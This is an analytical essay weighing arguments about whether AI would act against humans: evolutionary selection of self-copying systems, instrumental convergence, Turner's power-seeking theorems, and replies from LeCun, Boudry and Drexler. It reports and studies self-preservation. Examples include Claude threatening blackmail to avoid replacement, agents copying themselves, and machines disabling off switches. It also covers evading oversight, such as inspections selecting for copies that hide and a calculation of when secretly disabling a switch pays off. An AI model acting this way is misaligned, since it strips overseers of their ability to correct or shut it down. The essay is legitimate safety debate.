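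Their point about imperfect control is harder to answer. Antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply, and inspections could have the same effect. In the example of the greedy systems, retiring 15% of the copies each round wipes out the variant. But suppose a few copies are better at hiding, and inspectors catch only 5% of those each round. The relative growth of the hidden copies is then 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 per round, so if they start at 1% of the population, they reach half in about 104 rounds. The inspections delay the greedy systems but also select for the ones that evade inspection.

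### The dispute in PNAS

Boudry and his critics agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues argue, in passages that Boudry quotes, that nobody has central control over AI systems that anyone can download and modify. Hobbyists and competitors select among these systems, and some users may favour ones that evade filters or attack others. Müller and colleagues think this process is more like evolution in the wild than breeding on a farm.

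Boudry compares the selection of AI systems to medieval crop breeding, in which thousands of farmers each made their own choices. Because people apply so many different standards, AI systems should be less likely to all end up selfish. If criminals breed AI systems for attack, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions. This is a good answer as long as a person chooses every copy, but it doesn't apply to a program that copies itself onto computers without their owners' knowledge.

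Boudry doubts that even feral systems would destroy humanity. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe. He also expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but a feral AI system would have the same reason for restraint only while it needed people to run the power stations and replace broken chips. Hendrycks expects AIs eventually to stop depending on people. Boudry mentions one exception, that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but he thinks the comparison fails because feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people.

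Boudry condensed these arguments into a comment in PNAS, saying that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by how it behaves in tests, and a rare but catastrophic failure might not show up. For example, a system that fails disastrously once in every million uses has about a 99% chance of passing ten thousand tests.

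They also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions or exploited security holes to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledged that this behaviour was not yet a result of evolution, but said it could lead to an ecosystem. Finally, they argued that governments should take precautions before the danger is imminent, since some experts think society could collapse. This argument supports stricter rules even if Boudry is right about the timing, and he already agrees that self-replicating agents should probably be illegal.

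Evolution requires copies that vary and pass on their differences, so a lineage that learned to copy itself perfectly would stop evolving. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models met these conditions and selection made them better at replicating. But they depended on an environment controlled by humans to run and train them, much as a virus depends on a cell.

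Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when a system is moving from one scenario to the other. They would check whether it can copy itself, whether changes persist in those copies, what produces the changes, what decides which copies survive, and what the system can reach in the outside world. Developers would also keep records of each system's ancestry. Inspectors could then measure part of what is now disputed about timing.

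### Whether competition could produce cooperation

Selection can favour cooperation over ruthlessness. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a group that works together can defeat individuals who fight alone. He thinks that human kindness and friendship evolved for this reason, and that anger evolved partly to punish cheats. If many AI systems compete, they may develop similar values.

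A repeated game shows how this could work. Suppose two machines trade every day. If both are honest, each gains 3 points. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. In a single meeting, a machine gains more by cheating, whatever the other does. Over ten days, however, two machines that start honestly and then copy each other's previous move gain 30 points each. A machine that always cheats against such a partner gains 5 points on the first day and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

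Millidge lists several conditions for this kind of cooperation. The parties must meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved, be able to communicate, and both be able to gain from a deal. They also need roughly equal power. If one partner in the trading game were too weak to retaliate or walk away, it would have to keep trading honestly, and the other would earn 5 points every day by cheating, or 50 in all, which is more than it would earn by trading honestly.

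He acknowledges that AI systems might not meet the conditions. One system might become much stronger than the others, although he notes that being stronger than any one of them is very different from being stronger than all of them combined. Systems with a single goal would also have less to trade than humans, who want many things. And a sufficiently intelligent system might not need a general rule against cheating, because it could calculate each time whether cheating would benefit it.

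Machines that cooperated with one another might still exclude people. Hendrycks points out that although groups usually make better decisions than individuals, adding toddlers to a jury of adults doesn't improve its decisions. If humans had as little to offer advanced machines, the machines could trade honestly among themselves while treating people as a partner who can't retaliate. Hinton's chimp example suggests a similar problem, because the competition that made humans loyal to their own group also made them nasty to other groups. Millidge's argument gives good reason to doubt that competition must destroy every cooperative value, but it doesn't show that humans would benefit from the values that survived.

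### Self-interest and hostility

Selection could make machines self-interested without making them spiteful. A system that gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 4 can win a contest between the two, but in a population of a thousand it would fall behind the 998 others, which would benefit from the rival's loss without giving up any points. Spite is therefore more likely to spread where a few rivals compete directly, as two armies do, than in a large market.

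Self-interested machines would come into conflict with people who had something the machines could use or who tried to remove them. A greedy variant gains nothing by deceiving inspectors if nobody inspects it. Once people begin retiring copies, however, those that hide or resist will spread faster than the rest, unless they are caught too. Blind selection could thus produce machines that act against humans in general, since anyone with access to an off switch would threaten them. Their motive would resemble self-defence more than hatred, and they could have it without having belonged to one side in a human quarrel.

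Human rivalry would still make this more likely, because it would give companies and armies a reason to release systems early and inspect them less. But feral machines would keep competing for computers after their makers had stopped competing with one another. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will at first control which systems get copied. While they do, rivalry spreads whatever traits the winning side rewards, which could be obedience as easily as greed.

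## The view that almost any goal is enough

Selection needs a population of machines and many rounds of copying. Some researchers think a single machine with no competitors could also act against people, because almost any goal would give it a reason to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent out for coffee. The robot would avoid trucks even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's destroyed. For the same reason, it has a motive to stop anyone from switching it off.

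A robot designed to fetch coffee has no built-in motive to act against people, but staying in operation becomes an instrumental goal because the robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. If this argument holds in general, machines could act against people even if nobody built them to hate and no competition rewarded ruthless machines.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's theses

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems of many different designs would share a few "basic drives". He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers counteract it. In *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising*, Tucker quotes a later paper in which Omohundro lists drives towards self-protection, resource acquisition, replication and efficiency.

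One of Omohundro's examples is a robot whose goal is to play and win chess games. It will never win again once someone unplugs it, so if it picks whichever action leads to the most wins, it has a reason to protect its plug. If it believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently. The robot would be defending itself, as the grid system does when it cuts power to the control room.

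The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in 2012 as two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A machine could be far cleverer than any human and have making paperclips as its only goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some things improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. People could then predict part of what a machine will do without knowing its final goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare such agents to drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel.

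Yudkowsky and Soares worry about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at almost every mental task. They think the danger comes from indifference, not malice. They imagine a machine that has many strange goals, none of which it can best achieve by keeping people happy, alive and free. It would want matter and energy, which people also use, and to get beyond the reach of anyone who might shut it down. In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, another part of the supplement, they point out that a chess program can easily beat a human player without feeling competitive.

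On this view, the machine would also have a motive to stop people from building a second superintelligence, which might take a share of the resources or destroy the first. The motive would apply to humans in general, since any group with enough computers and knowledge could build a competitor. The machine would not control when one appeared, so it might act before it was ready.

### Whether intelligence would bring good goals

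Some philosophers doubt that a very intelligent machine could have a foolish or cruel goal. If it reasons better than people about everything else, they argue, it should also reason better about morality. And since people can question whether their own goals make sense, it should be able to as well. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that knowing what is right differs from wanting to do it. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might write excellent ethics papers but would have no reason to adopt a better goal, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

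A related objection draws on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, it seems that it must be motivated to act morally. Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, so internalism does not rule out such a machine.

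Dung also cites reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a reward and train a system to earn as much of it as possible. The method works for both sensible and silly rewards, and some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward at all to train a system to handle a wide range of real tasks. If some rewards wouldn't work, a broadly competent system couldn't have certain goals.

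Bostrom expects intelligent agents to protect their final goals from change, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. If so, a machine could stop wanting paperclips without making any mistake. But while it still wanted them, it would have a reason to avoid being unplugged.

### The steps from a goal to an attack

The full argument has several steps, and someone could accept the early ones and reject the later ones.

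1. The machine has a final goal and picks actions that it expects to advance that goal.
2. The goal gives little or no weight to human welfare.
3. Staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping options open would advance the goal.
4. The machine therefore pursues these things, and does so on a scale that affects people.
5. People stand in the way, because they can switch the machine off, use things it needs or build a competitor.
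6. Acting against people would advance the goal better than trading with them, persuading them or avoiding them.
7. The machine acts against people.

Some sceptics reject the argument because they deny that AI systems have goals of their own. The orthogonality thesis shows only that a machine indifferent to human welfare is possible, so showing that developers are likely to build one requires a further argument.

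Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring that a machine would seek power from the fact that power would help it achieve its goals. More money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, defenders of the argument must show that many kinds of machine would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad thinks they have mostly shown that power would be useful.

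Bostrom's argument also depends on an account of what counts as advancing a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The simplest account is that an action advances a goal if it makes success more likely, which is an easy test to pass. Suppose the coffee robot has a 99% chance of success and could raise it to 99.1% by taking control of the city's traffic lights. A robot that maximizes its chance of success will take control of them if doing so has no downside for it, while one that needs only a 99% chance will just cross the road.

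Even a goal that sounds modest may have no natural stopping point. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells a version of Bostrom's story in which a machine must make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it eventually turns the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

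### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of the argument in mathematical form. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. The agent chooses the actions that bring it the most reward over time.

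Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to one end state, where the robot will stay forever. The right path leads to a junction where the robot can choose among three end states. The robot knows the reward in each end state, but an observer doesn't. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest one, ignoring ties, so the right path is best in three cases out of four.

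Suppose there are ten end states and shutdown is one of them. If a robot's rewards are drawn at random, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the robot has a 90% chance of preferring to stay on. That chance is high because nine of the ten states require staying on, not because the robot has a special dislike of being off.

The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of them, so the other 18 favour going right. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, at least as many orders favour the larger branch as the smaller one.

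They also define how much power an agent has in a state *s*:

*Power*(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V\**(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E means the average over all the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front turns a long-run total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the end state on the left has a power of 1/2. The junction on the right has a power of 3/4, because the largest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 3/4.

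The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single final state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of others. Turner and colleagues keep the maze and the ghosts but vary the scoring rules, most of which look nothing like the game's own. Under most of these rules, an agent that maximizes its long-run average score does better by not dying immediately.

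### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward, so some orders are more likely than others. Thorstad (2024) makes this one of his main objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The theorem describes what would happen if designers used no judgement, but people need to know what machines will do given the choices designers actually make.

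In his 2026 paper, Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs to cross the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values helping most. By the counting used at the fork, 18 of the 24 ways of ordering his values would make some crime his favourite option. That does not mean he nearly became a criminal, because his values did not come from a random choice among the 24 orders. Adding more crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous either.

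The count also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that a machine can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are 9 other end states, a machine with randomly drawn rewards would prefer Dreamland in 90 cases out of 99, or about 91% of the time. If real machines would behave this way, Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. But if they would treat the 90 states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to whether they would accept shutdown.

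The second possibility seems more likely, since a machine that wants paperclips will find none in any of the 90 states. Defenders can reply that most goals concern the outside world, where a working machine can do many things and a machine in Dreamland can do nothing. This is a good reply, but it relies on an assumption about what machines will care about, and the theorem was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

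*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, shows that the machine doesn't have to be a perfect maximizer. In one example, a system receives a setting from 1 to 6 and chooses option A if the setting is 1 and option B otherwise. It isn't maximizing anything, but five of the six settings lead to B. The result requires the system to be "retargetable", meaning that a different setting can change its choice. It therefore doesn't apply to a "stubborn" system that always chooses A.

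A machine that accepted shutdown whatever its other goals were would be useful. Turner has since argued that predictions of this kind always depend partly on how a machine selects its plans. Two robots fetching coffee might face the same crowded pavement, and one might knock over a pedestrian to save ten seconds while the other waits. The crowd determines how much time a robot loses by waiting, but whether it waits depends on how the company built it. Defenders of the view can answer that companies reward success, and that training for speed alone favours the robot that doesn't wait.

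Training sometimes produces goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such errors become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

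This answer is evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about how a machine would act, because moral knowledge is distinct from moral motivation, as Dung notes, and because a chatbot only produces text.

AI Frontiers argues that newer training methods might make language models' goals less human. The models learn mainly by imitating human text, so their goals tend to resemble human ones, and the assumption that goals are drawn at random fits them poorly. But developers now also train them to find correct answers to hard problems by whatever reasoning works, which is closer to how AlphaZero learned to play board games with strategies that people find alien.

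Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also studies agents with random goals, but he makes almost no claims about how much more likely they are to choose more power than less. He suggests that the exact probabilities may not matter much, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is right, but the 50% would have to come from knowledge of how training shapes goals, not from a count of possible goals.

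### Wanting options and attacking people

Even a machine that wants power may have no reason to harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say nobody yet formally understands when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Tarsney gives an example in which it doesn't. Several friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that the group will accept any topping anyone suggests. Each has complete power over the pizza without having taken any from the others. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way.

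Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what follows if a machine's desires are random. He finds that the machine would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. Thorstad's 2024 paper reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open. None of these is a bias towards taking power from people. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, because it would leave a machine with fewer agents to interact with. For example, a chess robot that wanted human opponents would lose all of them.

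In a paper that is partly a reply to Gallow, Tarsney defines one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes or probabilities of outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

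Real choices rarely work like this, because gaining some options usually means losing others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto would let a machine rule out any one of them, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. A boost would let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. A machine that only wants to avoid one disaster would choose the veto, which rules the disaster out, while a machine that wants only one outcome would choose the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Neither the veto nor the boost is better for every goal, so an observer who doesn't know the machine's goal can't predict its choice.

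Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive when a machine has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to do almost anything helps with almost any goal. Suppose a machine rates its present prospects at 0.5, nearly absolute power at 0.9 and a failed attempt to gain that power at 0. It will try if the chance of failure is below about 44%. A machine that is doing well under human control, and so rates its present prospects at 0.85, will try only if that chance is below about 6%.

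A little concern for people might also be enough to restrain a machine. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare machines to countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. The earlier formula for spite can represent this concern with a slightly negative *s*. If *s* = −0.05, the machine counts a loss of 100 points to people as a loss of 5 points to itself. It will therefore reject a plan that causes that loss and gains it only 2 points, because the plan would leave it 3 points worse off.

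But a concern worth 5 points will not stop the machine if the same harm would gain it 1,000 points, so it matters whether the machine's goals are open-ended. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have at least some wants that no amount of resources would satisfy. With the matter and energy of other stars within reach, its possible gains would be enormous, far larger than those of a machine that only wanted a cup of coffee.

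*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) questions whether machines would recognise the same sources of power as people do. People see a bank account as a source of power because their picture of the world includes banks and property. A machine might represent the world differently, and it might then ignore the kinds of power that people worry about or seek kinds that nobody has thought to guard. This objection makes the argument's predictions less certain but no more reassuring. It also seems weaker for the off switch than for money, since a machine capable enough to be dangerous would probably learn what the switch does.

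### Conflict without human rivals

None of the seven steps requires groups of humans to compete. A peaceful world government could build a machine with a badly chosen goal, and people could still switch the machine off. If the argument holds in even one case, machines and humanity could come into conflict without human rivalry.

Most of the critics' objections don't affect this conclusion. Gallow and Thorstad doubt that a wide range of machines would seek dangerous amounts of power. This affects how likely a conflict is, but one such machine would be enough to cause one. Russell describes a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once and cure cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad doubts that a machine clever enough to do this would misunderstand its instructions so badly, but he doesn't claim it's impossible. If anyone did build such a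 machine, people would have to fight it to avoid becoming its test subjects, even though everyone involved had wanted to cure cancer.

Rivalry could still matter to several steps of the argument, since companies in a hurry may check a machine's goals less carefully. But Tarsney expects the argument to be less useful for prediction in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest agent can't hope for near-absolute power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that several superintelligences could agree to divide the resources among themselves. They would then all want to keep out newcomers, and so to stop people from ever building another superintelligence.

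## The view that machines would have no such motive unless people gave them one

The argument that almost any goal is enough assumes a machine that already has a final goal and acts on it. Several sceptics deny that capable machines would have such a goal unless people built it in. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist. They think people expect machines to want power because every intelligent creature people have met is a product of evolution.

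### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but say it doesn't supply the goal. Among our primate ancestors, clever individuals tended to gain rank and leave more offspring, so people came to associate intelligence with dominance. LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to.

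LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Since both sexes are intelligent, intelligence doesn't explain the fighting, and LeCun and Zador suggest that testosterone is a better predictor. AI systems never had to compete for mates or food, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

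Pinker makes a similar argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he blames the fear of robots on a "muzzy conception of intelligence" that confuses intelligence with a will to power. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry quotes Pinker's joke that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without producing "ruthless conquistadors". Boudry admits in a footnote that women still have a survival instinct and resist anyone who tries to change their goals. This weakens the joke as an argument about machines, because a machine could resist being switched off without wanting to conquer anything.

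LeCun has not softened his view. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that in an October 2026 interview LeCun also called Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded". Later that month in Seoul, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to Park (박, 2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The point about current AI differs from the elephant argument and may not hold for as long. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun is optimistic about reaching human-level AI within five to ten years. If he is right, the case for safety will have to depend on machines' goals and how people constrain them.

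The elephants do show that intelligence can exist without dominance. This is a good answer to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that anything that wants to survive learns to lie, and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that his view of evolution may be skewed. But the example doesn't answer Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, or Russell, whose coffee robot protects itself without any survival instinct. A sceptic still has to explain why a machine given a task wouldn't protect itself in order to finish it.

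### Two kinds of goal

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature has drives that persist in every situation, including a deep impulse to preserve itself. A computer program has a narrow target that applies only in a particular context. Boudry thinks most stories about AI takeovers start with a program's narrow target and quietly replace it with a creature's drives.

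Boudry's example in Human Progress is a chess program that picks the moves most likely to win but won't resist if someone switches it off just before checkmate. It chooses only between moves on the board, so protecting its plug isn't among its options. Omohundro's chess robot does protect its plug, because its goal is to win as many games as possible, and it has information about the plug and can act on it. Boudry argues that making the ordinary program better at chess would never turn it into Omohundro's robot.

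Boudry suggests that developers keep a machine's goals conditional and limited in time, so that it pursues its task only while it is running and always subject to new instructions. Developers could also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the machine's reward to zero. He rejects the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must protect its own existence, because it would build in a motive for self-preservation.

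The zero-reward rule works only if people notice the resistance. Suppose a machine earns 1 point for finishing a job, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.8 points. If it secretly disables the switch, it will finish the job but get nothing if inspectors catch it, so its expected reward is 1 − *p* points, where *p* is the probability of being caught. A machine that maximizes its expected reward will therefore leave the switch alone only if *p* is above 20%.

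Boudry also denies that language models deceive anyone in the full sense. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver, and genes for successful deception spread. A chatbot's lies don't help it spread once its developer has released it, so Boudry thinks it only appears to deceive. This distinction matters less if a motive is whatever explains behaviour, because victims lose the same money whether the deception is real or only apparent.

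Séb Krier of Google DeepMind describes such behaviour as role-play, an explanation that is easier to test. Given a story about a rogue AI, a model writes what a rogue AI would say, just as it would write love scenes for a romance novel. In Human Progress, Boudry uses this to explain a test in which the language model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. He still wouldn't give today's AI agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account, because role-play can do real damage.

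### Capability without a single agent

A machine could also be extremely capable without being an agent with its own goals. Slate Star Codex's review of Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which could translate puns across hundreds of languages better than any person but would still be a translation app.

Drexler develops the idea in *The Resource Frame* (2026), a revision of his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He thinks people wrongly picture AI as a creature instead of a resource, a pool of abilities that they can combine and direct. Evolution acts on whole organisms, which must stay alive to reproduce. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and the model's own survival is not part of the score. Unlike an animal, which starves if it does nothing, a model can sit unused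 for a year and lose nothing. Drexler says current systems therefore show "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role.

Many products also combine several models that start up for one task and then stop. Drexler proposes organising even very large projects this way. Some models would draft plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose a plan. Other models would then carry out parts of it with limited authority and resources, and still others would check the results. The planning models could be far more intelligent than people, because a plan is only a document until somebody acts on it.

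Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence holds under certain conditions, but one of them is that the system acts on final goals and doesn't merely reason about them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, also presents dangerous power-seeking as likely only under certain assumptions. Drexler acknowledges that a system can come to pursue goals, including survival, through trial-and-error training, imitation of people, or its design. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks developers can deal with it because it comes from particular choices and conditions.

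He also argues that the burden of proof is on his opponents, who must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that some safe designs exist. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable. But his opponents could make the weaker claim that someone will build a dangerous system. This could be true even if safe designs exist, because some developers might not use them.

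### People as the only source of hostility

The sceptics are more optimistic than Warwick, but like him and others who fear that people will build machines to hate, they trace a machine's hostility to the people who make it. LeCun and Zador say in Scientific American that people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war. Even then, they expect the robots to remain under human command, so "we will have only ourselves to blame".

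Warwick and the sceptics disagree about what people will do. Warwick expects rivalry to leave armies little choice, while the sceptics think developers have little reason to build a machine that turns on its owners and can decline to build one. The sceptics seem right about deliberate hostility, since an army wants its weapons to obey. Their argument is less convincing about control, because Warwick's general keeps his weapons running out of fear of the enemy, even though he could switch them off.

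If the sceptics are right, machines would attack people mainly because other people misused them. Rivalry would still be dangerous, because it gives people reasons to misuse machines, but the resulting war would be between humans. Treaties and police work would then do more to prevent it than research into machines' goals.

However, the claim that people must give machines a motive could mean that people must do so on purpose, or only that the motive must follow from a goal people set. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) warns of machines that do exactly what people ask. For example, an AI told to maximize a company's profits might decide to get rid of regulatory oversight, even though nobody asked it to attack the regulators. If setting the goal counts as giving the machine this motive, then people also gave the coffee robot its motive to protect its off switch. The sceptics therefore disagree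 with Russell only if they mean that people must give the motive on purpose.

Drexler, too, sees dangers besides deliberate misuse. He worries most about systems that become very good at pleasing people in ways that harm them, as social media feeds do when they keep users hooked. In the terms of the grid example, this harm is a side effect and requires no motive against anyone.

### Agents that work for longer

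Boudry quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who sees no reason why a superintelligent AI would do anything but wait for input. One objection is that companies now want agents that work towards a goal for hours or longer, and are building them. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay predicts that agents with fairly stable identities and goals will soon follow.

An agent could spend a month on a company's accounts and have no goal beyond them, so a long task does not require a broad goal. But longer tasks give an agent more reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose the only risk to a job is a 5% chance each day that someone switches the agent off. A one-day job has a 95% chance of success, so disabling the switch adds only 5 percentage points. A thirty-day job has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰), so disabling the switch adds about 79 points.

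Drexler's distinction between preserving knowledge and preserving a self suggests a remedy. If the agent saves its work every evening, another copy can continue the next day, so an interruption loses at most a day's work. This removes most of the agent's reason to resist an accidental shutdown. Saving the work doesn't help when people switch the agent off because they no longer want the job done, since an agent that cares only about finishing the job would lose its chance to do so.

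### Whether developers can decline

Developers can choose not to give a machine a hostile motive only if they can control which motives it gets. They can't write goals into a language model line by line, so they reward good behaviour and hope that it reflects the goal they had in mind. Nate Soares, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, argues that a system that mostly does what people want in training might do something very different if it became more capable, and he compares this to human evolution.

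Drexler replies that patterns a model has learned from human text depend on context and are easier to change than an animal's basic drives. This is a reason to expect fewer deep-seated motives, but it does not give developers full control. Boudry himself, who describes current agents as a "hot mess", says in Human Progress that models can lie and manipulate because people do, however hard developers try to remove this in later training. Developers can therefore give a model a habit of lying without choosing to.

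LeCun would solve the problem with a different kind of machine. Digital Watch reports that he expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, which would make them safe by construction, and that he compares the risk to that of aeroplanes. Explicit objectives would be easier to inspect than habits learned from text. But a machine that acts on its objectives could meet the condition that Drexler says instrumental convergence requires, at least if those objectives are final goals. Its safety would then depend on the guardrails. For example, a coffee robot with a rule against touching people could still lock the kitchen door to keep them from its off switch.

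### Whether talk of drives helps prediction

Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that a cunning AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. People who doubt that machines have drives may still find it useful to talk as if they did.

Krier took up the same question when he criticised Plan A, a proposal for managing advanced AI from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. He called its picture of AI the "Sand God" view and said the dispute was about whether AI must arrive as "a unitary entity with drives of its own", not about how capable it would become. The AI Futures Project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that people inside the leading AI companies also talk about models' motivations,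 because treating models as if they had beliefs and goals is useful and helps predict their behaviour. It added that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals.

Boudry thinks this last point misreads Krier. He says Krier used "unitary" to mean that each AI's goals would fit together well enough for people to treat it as a single agent, not that there would be only one AI. That seems the better reading, since a world with a thousand such agents would still fit the picture Krier rejects.

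The point about prediction is stronger, but it proves less than the AI Futures Project needs. People can predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it wants the room to be 20 degrees, but they would be wrong to conclude that it will stop someone from unplugging it. A description that predicts behaviour in some situations may fail in others, so both the project and the sceptics have to establish where a system will keep acting as if it had a given goal. The sceptics' term "role-play" is an improvement on "drives" only if it predicts the behaviour better.

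### What would count against the view

If alarming behaviour is role-play, it should change when the story changes. The sceptics' view would therefore be hard to defend if a system pursued an aim that nobody intended across many settings, particularly if it kept doing so after developers tried to train the aim out. A single frightening conversation wouldn't be enough to show that the view is wrong.

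Suppose an agent that sorts invoices learns that the company will replace it, and copies itself to another computer. Researchers could repeat the test without any office drama in its emails, and then with weather records instead of invoices. If the agent still copies itself, role-play becomes a less likely explanation. They could then tell it that its replacement will do the job better. If it was protecting itself only to get the work done, it should now stop, provided it believes them. If it carries on, it may want to keep running for its own sake. Either result would count against the sceptics, because nobody deliberately gave the agent even an instrumental motive to protect itself.

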